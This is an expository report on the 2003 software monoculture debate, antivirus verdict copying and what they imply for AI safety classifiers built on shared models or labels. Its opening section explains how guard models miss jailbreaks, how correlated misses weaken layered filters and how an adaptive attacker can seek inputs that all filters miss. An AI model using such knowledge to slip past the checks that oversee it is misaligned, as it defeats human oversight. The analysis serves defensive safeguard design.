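# The software monoculture debate and antivirus detection copying as precedents for shared AI safeguards

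## Why safeguards that share a part can fail together

A software monoculture is a population of computer systems so alike that one flaw exists in nearly all of them. The word comes from farming, where a single blight can ruin a region that grows one variety of one crop. In 2003 seven security researchers argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture. Tests in 2009 and 2010 showed a similar problem in antivirus software, where firms were adopting each other's errors. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of this problem, because many of them can screen what their systems read and write with the same ready-made filter, or train different filters on the same recorded verdicts.

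### Flaws, exploits, worms and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. Creating an exploit takes effort because somebody has to find the flaw, understand it and build something that triggers it reliably. But an exploit that works on one machine will generally work on any other machine running the same program with the same settings.

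A worm automates most of the remaining work. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, define it as a self-contained program that copies itself and usually runs without any action by a user. One kind infects machines through a flaw in a network service. Each infected machine then infects others, in a cascade failure that continues as long as the worm finds more machines with the flaw.

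The usual remedy is a patch, a change to installed software that corrects the flaw, but patches are often late. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, give several reasons. The vendor may need days, weeks or months to release a patch after the flaw is public, or may no longer support the program. The organisation that runs the program may have to test the patch or wait for a scheduled outage before installing it. Attackers also read the public announcements, so the risk usually rises once a flaw is known.

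### How antivirus software reaches a verdict

An antivirus engine is the part of an antivirus product that decides whether a file is malicious. The oldest method is to search the file for signatures. A signature is a sequence of bytes that analysts have found in one piece of malware (malicious software) and, as far as they know, nowhere else. Rutgers University's *Defenses Against Malware* explains that analysts run a new sample on an isolated machine, pick out such a sequence and add it to a database, and the engine then compares every file with that database. Matching is fast and seldom flags a harmless file by mistake. However, it cannot recognise malware that nobody has analysed yet, and malware authors can defeat it by compressing or encrypting their programs so that the bytes change from copy to copy.

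Heuristic analysis looks for suspicious features in a file, such as encrypted sections or an odd combination of system functions. Each feature adds to a score, and the antivirus engine flags the file when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold produces false positives (harmless files flagged as harmful), while a high one produces misses (harmful files let through). No threshold avoids both errors, because legitimate publishers use some of the same compression tools as malware authors.

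Behavioural analysis runs a file in a sandbox, a sealed-off operating system, and records which files the program changes, which network addresses it contacts, and whether it sets itself to start with the computer. Disguising its bytes does not hide malware from this method, but some malware lies dormant for days or checks for signs of a sandbox before acting. Modern products combine all these methods.

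Detection methods don't give certainty about a new file, so an antivirus company has good reason to look at what its competitors concluded. A multiscanner makes that easy by running one file through many antivirus engines and reporting each verdict. VirusTotal uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, according to its *How it works*. Its reports show how many engines flagged the file (44 out of 60 in the sample in VirusTotal's *Reports*), followed by each engine's finding and any name the engine gives the malware.

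VirusTotal began as an exchange in which users who sent in a suspicious file got many opinions on it, and antivirus companies got new samples. The companies also receive the scan results and, in VirusTotal's words, "use results to improve their own systems". Knowledge of new malware spreads quickly this way, but mistakes can too. A label is a recorded verdict that an item is malicious or clean, and label copying means adopting another company's label without checking the file.

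### How an AI safety classifier works

A safety classifier, or guard model, judges whether an AI system's input or output is harmful. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests, but people can get around this training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. *GLiGuard* (2026) cites this weakness as the reason for adding a separate check.

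Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort such checks by whether they act before the language model runs, inside it while it runs, or after it. When a check blocks something, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier of the first kind, which reads only the user's request and labels it safe or unsafe before the language model runs. This saves computation, but the classifier must judge the request without knowing how the model would have answered. A classifier placed after the model can read the answer, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes its task as deciding whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. Some guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, do both jobs. *Bielik Guard* (2026) credits Llama Guard with pioneering the use of a language model for this purpose.

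Some checks are fixed rules written by people, but a guard model learns from examples. Its developers collect prompts and responses, label each one as safe or unsafe (often with a category of harm), and adjust the model's internal numbers to make its verdicts match the labels as closely as they can. The model then applies whatever patterns it has learned to new text.

The labels may come from human annotators or from other AI models. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes OutGuard, an output classifier trained on labels from language models that its developers prompted to judge harmfulness. If a judging model mislabels a harmful answer as safe, the new classifier learns to repeat the error.

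Misses and false positives mean the same here as in antivirus work. Wang and colleagues measure misses as the share of attacks that pass the check, and false positives as the share of harmless requests it blocks.

### What safeguards can have in common

In a common-mode failure, several safeguards or systems fail together from one shared cause. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in its standard vocabulary for engineers, uses an overlapping term, common cause failure, for failures that would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* gives vibration, heat, miscalibration and poor maintenance as examples of causes in machinery. In software, the cause can be a part that the safeguards share. That part may be the code or model, the labels, or the update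 channel, and an error spreads differently through each.

The simplest case is shared code, where two products contain the same component or two classifiers are built on the same model. *ExpGuard* (2026) records that Meta made Llama Guard by further training its Llama 2 model, and that the developers of another classifier, Aegis-Guard, started from Llama Guard. An input that exploits a weakness in Llama 2 may fool both classifiers, unless later training happened to remove the weakness.

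Products that share no code may still have been trained on the same labels. If one of those labels is wrong, each product will give the same wrong answer about that item. Reading the code will not show why, because each program is working as its designers intended.

A vendor uses an update channel to deliver new signatures, code or model versions to its customers. A faulty release quickly reaches everyone on the channel, even if no attacker is involved. Repairs travel by the same route, so slowing the channel delays them too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes update management as a trade-off between installing critical patches quickly and testing them thoroughly.

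One old remedy is to buy antivirus software from two vendors, which Souppaya and Scarfone suggest for important machines such as mail servers. They reason that one product may contain an exploitable flaw, and that one vendor may issue a signature update that causes problems or issue an update hours after a competitor. Using two products requires more administration, training, hardware and software. The two vendors will usually have separate code and update channels, but both may take their verdicts on which files are malicious from the same source, and the customer has no easy way to find out.

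### The joint miss rate of two filters

Suppose a developer runs two filters on the same items and blocks anything that either one flags. A harmful item gets through only if both miss it. If each filter misses a share p of the harmful items, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is p × p.

If the misses are related, that product is wrong, and the correction is their covariance, which measures how much more often they coincide than chance would make them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives this in one line from the definition of covariance. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same identity with the correlation of the misses, ρ, which is the covariance on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two filters miss exactly the same items. For filters with equal miss rates it becomes:

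joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Take p = 5% and a batch of 10,000 harmful items, of which the first filter misses 500.

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Items that both filters miss | Items that the second filter rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 475 |
| 0.5 | about 2.6% | about 260 | about 240 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 0 |

At ρ = 1, the second filter is effectively a copy of the first. It returns the same wrong verdict on all 500 items that the first one missed, so the developer pays to run two filters but gets the protection of one. Even at ρ = 0.1, the pair lets through about 0.7%, nearly three times as much as an independent pair would. At ρ = 0.5, it lets through more than ten times as much as an independent pair.

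Making safeguards independent can also increase false alarms. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless items will together block almost 2% of them if their errors are unrelated, but only 1% if their errors are identical.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* treats the same problem in the setting of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

That 2026 paper divides the failures of two barriers into those from a common cause, which defeats both at once, and those that affect each barrier independently. If the common cause occurs with probability q, and each barrier otherwise fails with probability r, both fail with probability q + (1 − q)r². Suppose a shared part accounts for half of each filter's 5% miss rate, so that q is 2.5%. The pair then misses about 2.6%, which corresponds to a ρ of just under 0.5. Even if the rest of both filters were perfect, the pair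 would still miss 2.5%.

Two filters can have a positive ρ without sharing a part. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's point that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs written by separate teams fail together more often than chance would predict, even if the teams never communicate. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with separately generated programs in which two or more failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

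The correlation between AI safeguards' misses can vary widely depending on which safeguards are paired. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, systems that operate software tools on a user's behalf. The test set held 560 actions that a check should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. The judges missed 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which gives a ρ of about 0.43 under the formula. When Yang paired a judge that missed 10.5% with fixed text-matching rules that missed 13.4%, the two together missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts. The rules were therefore a more useful addition than a second judge, even though they missed more actions on their own.

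Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from hard cases and how much from something the judges had in common. The test also did not include attackers who adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so a low correlation between two filters on a fixed set of examples does not guarantee that they will stop someone looking for items both miss.

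Computer security has a longer record of such attackers, and of shared parts that failed without an attacker. This report covers two episodes from that record, the dispute over Microsoft's dominance and the copying of antivirus verdicts, and what they show about AI safeguards that many developers share.

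## The 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance and the debate it started

### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers, with the number of infections doubling about every 37 minutes. The Slammer worm (also called Sapphire), which appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, spread much faster. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated that Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses and regarded that as a minimum.

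Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server and a desktop version of it. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Six months later, tens of thousands of machines still lacked the patch. The exploit fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply from the target, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. A machine infected with Slammer could therefore send copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second early on.

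The Slammer worm contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic did harm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with the data-entry terminals of the 911 service in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites began blocking the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved the congestion but saved almost no machines, because Slammer had already reached nearly all those it could infect.

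### The argument of *CyberInsecurity*

Eight months later, on 24 September 2003, seven security specialists published a report on what they saw as the underlying problem. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore open to the same worms at the same time. Dan Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of the security firm @stake. His co-authors included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who later criticized the argument.

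The 2003 report begins with two ways an attack on computers can threaten a whole society. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as airport flight control, or it can cascade from one machine to the next. A government can identify its unique systems and spend heavily on guarding them. It can't do that for the millions of home and office computers at the edge of the network, whose owners have little skill and whose processing power grows every year.

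A cascade spreads easily when its victims resemble each other. Geer and colleagues write that Slammer and an earlier worm, Nimda, "did not have to guess much about the target computers" because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Redundancy helps against random failures, since two machines will seldom break together, but not against a cascade, because a spare with the same flaw falls to the same exploit. Geer and colleagues conclude that only diversification, meaning more than one kind of computer and operating system, can limit a cascade.

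Microsoft's dominance made diversification hard. The research firm IDC put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com estimated its market share at more than 97%. According to Geer and colleagues, Microsoft kept customers from leaving by tightly integrating its applications and operating system through undocumented interfaces that it could change at will. People who exchanged files with Office users also needed Office. Geer and colleagues thought the tight integration was deliberate, and pointed out that Apple's Safari browser also shared components with its operating system but was easy to replace.

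Tight integration also makes software more complex, and a defender has to close every way into a program while an attacker needs only one. According to the report, once software passes a certain level of complexity, repairing one flaw is likely to create another. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by 16 September that year, roughly one every six days. Many home users could not keep up, and the operators of critical systems did not dare install patches casually, so the number of machines with known flaws grew.

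Geer and colleagues opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company because it would create two monopolies. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and support Office on Linux and Mac OS X as well as Windows. They also wanted users to be able to sue over harm from security flaws. Where a government could not change Microsoft's conduct, they proposed that no operating system be allowed to run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in a government.

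The authors said the same reasoning would apply to any company with similar dominance. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) quotes an interview in which Geer says, "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad."

### Weak steps in the report

Some of the report's supporting steps are much weaker than its central argument. The weakest is the estimate that Microsoft's products would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. Geer and colleagues started from a "consensus" figure that Microsoft's systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones. They then applied a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code volume, which makes Microsoft's systems 16 to 36 times as complex, and assumed that flaws grow in proportion to complexity.

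The ratio depends heavily on the exponent. If flaws grew in proportion to code, the ratio would be 4 to 6, and an exponent of 1.5 would give about 8 to 15. The report called its range a default assumption and did not compare it with a count of flaws. One rough count pointed the other way: Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, told his clients that 16 of the 29 advisories issued in the previous year by the Computer Emergency Response Team, a body that warns the public of security flaws, involved Linux or other open-source products. This count isn't a fair test, because "open source" covers many separate products and people do not search all software equally hard for flaws, but it does not support a ratio of fifteen to one.

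The report is careless with figures in places. Geer and colleagues write that the code of Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser grew by 220% a year and its complexity by 380%. The second figure is right only if the code grew *to* 2.2 times its former size. Growth *by* 220% would make the code 3.2 times its former size, and squaring that gives a rise in complexity of about 920%. They also write that Nimda and Slammer attacked millions of Windows computers, but Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 for Slammer, "perhaps considerably more".

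These errors don't undermine the monoculture argument, which depends on how many machines share each flaw rather than how many flaws a program has. A very well-made program on 97% of desktops would have fewer flaws, but each one would still expose nearly every desktop to attack. The estimate served to blame Microsoft in particular.

The 50% cap is a more serious weakness because it was the report's most concrete remedy. The report asserts that the cap would "moot monoculture risk" but gives no calculation that leads to 50% rather than 30% or 10%. In a debate the following year, Geer put the danger point at 50%, "or possibly, 43%", according to an audience member's notes (cdevers, 2004, *USENIX '04*).

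### The publisher, and Geer's dismissal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group in Washington, published the report and wrote its introduction. Its members included Sun Microsystems and Oracle, both direct competitors of Microsoft, and the association had supported the American and European investigations of the company, according to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003). Geer said that the report was a personal initiative of its seven authors and that nobody had funded it. CCIA's president, Ed Black, said that his organisation had no role in the content. Americans for Technology Leadership, another lobby group, which had Microsoft among its ten founding members, attacked the report as a "shameless" campaign on behalf of a few large companies.

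@stake, which earned a large part of its income from Microsoft, dismissed Geer the day after the report was published and backdated the dismissal to 23 September, the day before publication. An @stake official told Computerworld, on condition of anonymity, that the issue was respect for clients, not the report's content. *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003) quotes an @stake spokeswoman answering "Absolutely not" to the suggestion that Microsoft had pressed for the dismissal. Microsoft also denied any role (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). Schneier, who sat on @stake's advisory board, believed there had been pressure, though perhaps not overt. None of these accounts contains evidence that Microsoft asked for the dismissal.

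CCIA and Microsoft settled in November 2004. Microsoft agreed to join the association and compensate it for some of its legal expenses, and CCIA dropped its plan to take its challenge to the US antitrust judgment to the Supreme Court (Microsoft, 2004). Mail & Guardian's *Judge puts Microsoft deal under scrutiny* (2004) mentions reports of a $20 million settlement and Nokia's decision to quit the association in protest. CCIA, which published the report, therefore had a commercial interest in its conclusion. But even Chris Wysopal, @stake's director of research, who found the report one-sided, described diversity as a widely held principle of security.

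### What diversity costs

A Microsoft spokesman complained that the report pointed out the problems of a monoculture and none of its advantages. The main advantage is lower cost. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), said that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers. Many have also written their own applications, which they would have to redevelop for each additional platform. Aucsmith compared these companies with an airline, which does not buy as many types of aircraft as possible just because a design defect could ground one type.

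The comparison works for cost but not for risk. An airline with one type of aircraft and a company with one operating system both risk a common-mode failure, but the company also risks a cascade that somebody starts on purpose. A defect in one aircraft does not spread to the others, and normally nobody is looking for defects in order to ground the fleet.

Geer did not dispute that diversity was expensive. He replied that a monoculture also has a hidden cost in the growing labour of the administrators who patch and monitor it. But a company deciding whether to diversify compares only its own costs, even though its machines, once infected, also attack other people's computers. Geer and his colleagues called this a market failure and therefore wanted governments to impose diversity.

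Companies stayed with Windows because they judged that diversifying would be too expensive. After Slammer disrupted operations at Continental Airlines, the company's director of information security, Andre Gold, considered diversifying. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) quotes him as saying that "it came down to economics", because every additional platform would need specialised staff. Other security chiefs told eWeek much the same. If a company that had suffered from the worm would not pay for diversity, others were unlikely to do so voluntarily.

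In that article, Schneier still defended the 2003 report and thought the risk had grown. By 2010 he had moved much closer to Aucsmith's view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he argues that the original analysis downplayed the drawbacks of diversity, which affect security as well as budgets. He writes that a single operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators.

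### Whether Windows machines were really alike

The security specialist Marcus Ranum denied that a monoculture existed. He wrote in an essay that his own computer was a "bewildering combination" of default settings, patch levels, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus signatures, and that a monoculture would require every system to have the same ones. In a mailing-list post, Ranum (2005) called the concept "ridiculous" as applied to software at that time.

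Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, also said that Windows machines were more diverse than most people thought. He was debating Geer on 30 June 2004 at a conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. In his prepared text for the debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), Geer replied to Ranum. He argued that machines form a monoculture if the share with a common vulnerability exceeds some critical threshold, even if the machines are not identical, and called this "a threshold you may recognize only after you have crossed it".

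Later evidence gave Ranum some support. Schneier's 2010 essay cites the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible targets. The rest escaped because they had up-to-date antivirus software, were on locked-down networks, or differed in some other way. Schneier wrote that the first flaw in the 2003 argument was that computers are less uniform than a field of potatoes.

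But a difference protects a machine only if it affects something the exploit needs. A firewall that blocked the port Slammer used protected a computer from Slammer, while an unusual browser setting did not. Because these differences are unplanned, nobody knows in advance how many machines a new exploit will reach. Differences in patch level, which Ranum listed, give no protection against a flaw that has no patch. Geer stressed this in the debate, saying that all the worldwide outbreaks so far had used flaws that were already public and that the greater danger lay in flaws only a professional attacker knew about. He suspected that the Witty worm of 2004, which appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed, was the work of somebody who had known about the flaw earlier.

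A related objection was that everyone on the internet shares its protocols anyway. Wysopal remarked that problems in TCP/IP, the basic rules for moving data, affect every connected computer, yet nobody had stopped using it. Geer distinguished a protocol from the programs that implement it. If many independently written programs follow one standard, a flaw in one program doesn't affect the others. The danger comes when everyone uses the same program. Geer's example was ASN.1, a notation for describing data that is so complicated that virtually the whole world relied on a single compiler for it. In Geer's view, this explained the previous year's attacks on network-management software. Schneier agreed in 2010 that different implementations are good, but thought they could not protect anyone completely because computers that are too different cannot communicate.

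### Whether two platforms would be enough

Charney's other argument was against the proposed remedy, diversifying operating systems. If Windows and Linux each had half the market, attackers could write a worm that worked on both, or launch two worms at once. The 2003 report itself contains evidence for this, since Nimda could spread through any of five separate flaws. Attackers might also target only one platform, because an attack can disrupt the network without infecting many machines. Slammer had done so with less than 0.2% of the computers on the internet. Charney said that diversifying would make a difference only if one split operating systems "not into two but into millions".

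A short calculation supports him on worms like Slammer. A worm that tries random addresses finds new victims at this rate:

new victims per infected machine per second = addresses tried per second × vulnerable machines ÷ 4.3 billion possible addresses

Halving the number of vulnerable machines therefore halves the rate at which a worm spreads. Slammer's infections would have doubled about every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, and the worm would have taken about twenty minutes instead of ten to infect most of its targets, but no administrator could have responded in that time either. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, and concluded that less popular software had become a viable target for worms.

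Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who attended the debate, described it the next day in *Monoculture Debate*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). A reader replied with a sharper version of Charney's point. If Windows, Macintosh and Linux each had a third of the market, and capturing any one of them were enough to flood the internet with traffic, attackers would have three chances to find a suitable flaw instead of one. Felten accepted that modest diversity might increase the danger from such floods, but thought it would slightly reduce the danger from attacks that wipe hard disks.

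An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that each platform has a 10% chance each year of being hit by an exploit that captures every machine running it, that these events are independent, and that the platforms have equal market shares.

| Platforms | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all fall | Average share of machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
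| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | about 27% | 0.1% | 10% |

On these assumptions, diversity makes a total loss much rarer and a partial loss more common, but it does not reduce the average loss. Several platforms are therefore better for someone who fears that every computer in the country will lose its data on the same day, while a single platform is better for someone who fears a flood of traffic, which takes only a small share of the machines. The assumption that platforms fail independently overstates the benefit of diversity, because an attacker who wants a total loss can prepare an exploit for each platform and release them together. On the other hand, the 10% might be lower for a platform with fewer users, because attackers have less to gain from it.

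The last of the three flaws Schneier identified is that two operating systems add little diversity. Potatoes in South America come in hundreds of varieties, he wrote, and a network with two operating systems is hardly comparable: "two is little better than one". He added that a diverse network is less secure because it is open to attacks on any of its components, which corresponds to the table's risk that at least one platform falls. But if the platforms' flaws are independent, having two greatly reduces the risk of losing everything, so Schneier's verdict is too sweeping.

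A Google engineer in the audience reported that diversity had not helped Google. The company ran several platforms, and a single attack from Windows machines could still swamp its Unix servers and use up the bandwidth. Geer replied that limiting each machine's bandwidth could help. A reader commenting on Schneier (2005), *Monocultures and Operating Systems*, suggested that a company could also contain an outbreak by keeping one operating system and dividing its network into ten parts with firewalls between them. This is much easier than supporting ten operating systems, but it offers little protection against an exploit that arrives through traffic the firewalls have to let in.

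Charney also observed that monoculture has little to do with much serious computer crime. A spy who wants to read an organisation's files for years will avoid anything as conspicuous as a worm. Perry Metzger, who co-wrote the 2003 report, objected from the audience that this was beside the point, because nobody had claimed that diversity would fix everything. He said Charney had hardly addressed the problems that a monoculture does cause.

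The moderator, Avi Rubin, asked the audience to vote before and after the debate. Most supported Geer's proposition that monoculture is a danger to security, and fewer supported Charney's, that the proposed remedy would do little to make anyone safer. Charney gained some votes by the end, but Geer kept a clear majority. The two propositions are compatible, and Felten voted for both each time. He thought greater diversity would improve security but that the critics of monoculture had no compelling remedy. He hoped real competition would provide one, because less common products attract fewer attacks, which gives customers a reason to switch to them. In a comment on Felten's account, Geer took Charney's focus on the remedy as an admission that the danger was real.

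The predicted collapse had not happened by 2010. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that year that the internet continued "to rumble along" despite constant break-ins, because companies had become good at restoring their systems. Attackers had also turned to quietly stealing data, as the spies Charney described had always done. This record counts against the more alarming predictions of 2003 and 2004. It is weaker evidence about a government that sets out to destroy another country's computers, since that attacker would want the mass failure that thieves avoid.

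### Artificial diversity

During the debate, Rubin asked how anyone could promote diversity when only a handful of serious operating systems existed. Geer suggested using some of computers' growing power to make each one slightly different inside, for instance by giving every machine its own instruction set. This approach, called artificial diversity, automatically varies copies of the same program so that one exploit does not work on all of them. It avoids much of the cost that Aucsmith described, because users still see one product and programmers still write for one platform. It also comes closer to Charney's millions of versions than any cap on market share could.

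The methods work because many attacks require precise knowledge of a program's internals. Slammer, for example, used a buffer overflow, which is possible when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory (a buffer) for incoming data but doesn't check the data's length. If an attacker sends too much data, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program will carry out next. The attacker can replace that address with one that makes the program jump to code of their choice. To do this, the attacker must know which address to write, and it is usually the same in all identical copies of a program.

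Memory layout randomisation removes that certainty by placing important parts of a program at different addresses on different machines. An exploit with the wrong address usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would include the technique, and Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". He said the idea had gone from a reason to be fired to a product plan at Microsoft in under three years.

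Instruction-set randomisation defends against code that an attacker injects. The defender scrambles the numbers that encode a legitimate program's instructions, using a secret key that differs from machine to machine. The computer unscrambles each instruction just before running it. An attacker who does not know the key cannot scramble the injected code to match, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense, and it typically stops working after two to four instructions.

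Both techniques depend on a secret, and attackers can guess or steal secrets. If a program has 65,536 possible layouts and a worm guesses one at random, its first attempt captures about one machine in 65,536 and crashes the program on most of the others. That would stop a worm like Slammer, but an attacker targeting one server can try again each time the program restarts. Cox, Evans and colleagues note in *N-Variant Systems* that researchers had already demonstrated remote attacks on both memory layout randomisation and instruction-set randomisation.

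Their own design, the N-variant system, does not rely on secrets. It runs two or more altered versions of a program side by side and sends every input to all of them, while a monitor compares their behaviour. In the simplest case, there are two versions, and any memory address that is valid in one is invalid in the other. Ordinary requests produce the same result in both, but an exploit that contains a fixed address causes an error in at least one. The monitor then stops both versions and restarts them in a clean state. This happens even if the attacker knows exactly how the versions differ.

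Cox and colleagues state two conditions for this guarantee. The versions must stay in equivalent states on all normal inputs, and any input that compromises one version must push another into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm. They admit that fully proving the first condition is unlikely to be feasible for real software, so they rely on partial checks. The system also has to process each request at least twice. Its advantage over programs from separate teams, which may contain the same mistakes by coincidence, is that the designers choose how the versions differ and know which class of attack this defeats, though other attacks remain possible.

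### A monoculture with artificial diversity added

In 2007 the US Air Force was moving its desktop computers to nearly identical versions of one operating system and one set of applications, and it asked for advice on the security risks. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not Bruce Schneier) convened a workshop with 18 speakers from universities and industry, including Microsoft. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, recommends going ahead with the monoculture and adding artificial diversity. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) call the same combination "a very sensible defense" and write that the conventional view of monocultures is oversimplified and misleading.

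Their analysis depends on what attackers exploit. A configuration attack exploits the way someone set up a machine. A technology attack exploits a programming or design error in the software, as Slammer did. A trust attack exploits the access that one machine grants to another.

| Kind of attack | Effect of a monoculture | Effect of artificial diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Helps the defender: experts can prepare one careful set-up for all machines | None |
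| Technology | Helps the attacker: one exploit works everywhere | Stops some attacks, usually by turning them into crashes |
| Trust | No direct protection, but fewer different ways in than a mixed network has | None |

The case for the monoculture comes from the first row. When every machine has its own set-up, administrators are unlikely to have configured all of them correctly. With one approved configuration, experts can put all their effort into getting it right. Schneier made the same point in 2010 by quoting Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard it.

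How much this matters depends on how common configuration attacks are, and the workshop had no figures. The participants believed that such attacks were the dominant kind, and the report suggests that the National Security Agency could confirm this. The report also predicts that once the easy configuration errors are gone, attackers will turn to flaws in the shared software, where a monoculture is weakest. It therefore urges the Air Force to replace Windows XP quickly with Vista, which randomised the operating system's memory layout, and to press application makers to add similar protection.

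The protection is only partial even against technology attacks, because it works only with some probability and did not yet cover programs in interpreted languages. It also turns a break-in into a crash. A bank might prefer a crashed server to stolen records, but a military command system that stops working during combat has failed at its main task. A worm that crashes every machine it cannot capture might still cause disruption like Slammer's.

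Diversity is usually recommended as a defence, but it can make trust attacks easier. Computers on an organisation's network generally trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who captures one can use it to reach the rest. If the machines run different systems, the attacker can choose the one with the most convenient flaw, which raises the risk that at least one platform falls. Birman and Schneider's workshop report recommends limiting that trust by giving each machine and program only the permissions it needs. Randomising memory would not stop the attacker from spreading this way, because a captured machine can use its legitimate access without exploiting any flaw in the others.

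Artificial diversity changes how a program works internally but not what it does, so an attack that misuses one of the program's intended functions will succeed against every version. The workshop's example was web-based email that can download and run code from elsewhere. The same limit applies to shared standards, because if a standard permits something dangerous, every program that follows the standard permits it too.

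## What an attacker gains when one exploit works everywhere

### Fixed cost and reach

Felten hoped that customers would switch to less common products because attackers pay less attention to them. The reason for that neglect is mostly economic. An attacker pays for an exploit once, however many machines it works on, while the income grows with each machine captured:

profit = machines captured × income per machine − cost of the exploit

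If a million machines all run one platform and each is worth 5 cents to an attacker who captures it, a single exploit brings in $50,000. If the machines are split equally among four platforms with no flaws in common, each exploit captures 250,000 machines and brings in $12,500.

| Cost of one exploit | Profit with one platform | Profit with four platforms, one exploit for each |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | loss of $30,000 |
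| $5,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| $500 | $49,500 | $48,000 |

With these invented numbers, four platforms deter a profit-seeking attacker only if an exploit costs between $12,500 and $50,000. Above that range, an attack wouldn't be worthwhile even if everyone used the same platform, and below it, the attacker can afford exploits for all four.

Attacking a different operating system takes more than a new exploit. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, the computer scientist Stefan Savage says attackers must also learn new skills, acquire new software and even pick up new slang. Windows attackers could also draw on an established trade in malware and the tools for writing it. Antti Tikkanen of the security firm F-Secure says there was no real market like this for Macs, so attackers had to build their own tools. This protection can disappear once somebody sells the tools. In 2011, Computerwoche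 reported that criminals were selling a kit for making Mac malware, which the security firm CSIS called the first of its kind.

One exploit can also work on several different platforms if they share components. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto represent this in *Software diversity* by linking each machine to the flaws it contains. If 1,000 machines have 3 flaws each, drawn evenly from a pool of 30, an exploit for one flaw reaches 100 machines. But if a flaw is in a component that every machine runs, an exploit for it reaches all 1,000, however much the machines differ otherwise.

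Neti and colleagues also show why owners may not diversify even when it would benefit them. Suppose two owners run the same software, sharing a flaw costs each of them c, and switching costs a smaller amount, w. Each would prefer the other to switch. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each stays with probability (c + w)/2c. If switching costs half as much as sharing the flaw, each owner stays 75% of the time, and both stay 56% of the time.

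### O'Donnell's prediction about Macs

Adam O'Donnell, then at the security company Cloudmark, used attackers' incentives to predict when malware authors would start targeting Macs. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) assumed that all Windows users ran antivirus software, that no Mac users did, and that every computer was worth the same to an attacker.

Let f be the Macs' share of all computers and p the fraction of attacks that antivirus software stops on Windows. An attack on Macs then captures a share f of all computers, and an attack on Windows captures (1 − f)(1 − p). The attacker is indifferent when these are equal:

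f = (1 − f)(1 − p)

Solving for f gives:

f = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

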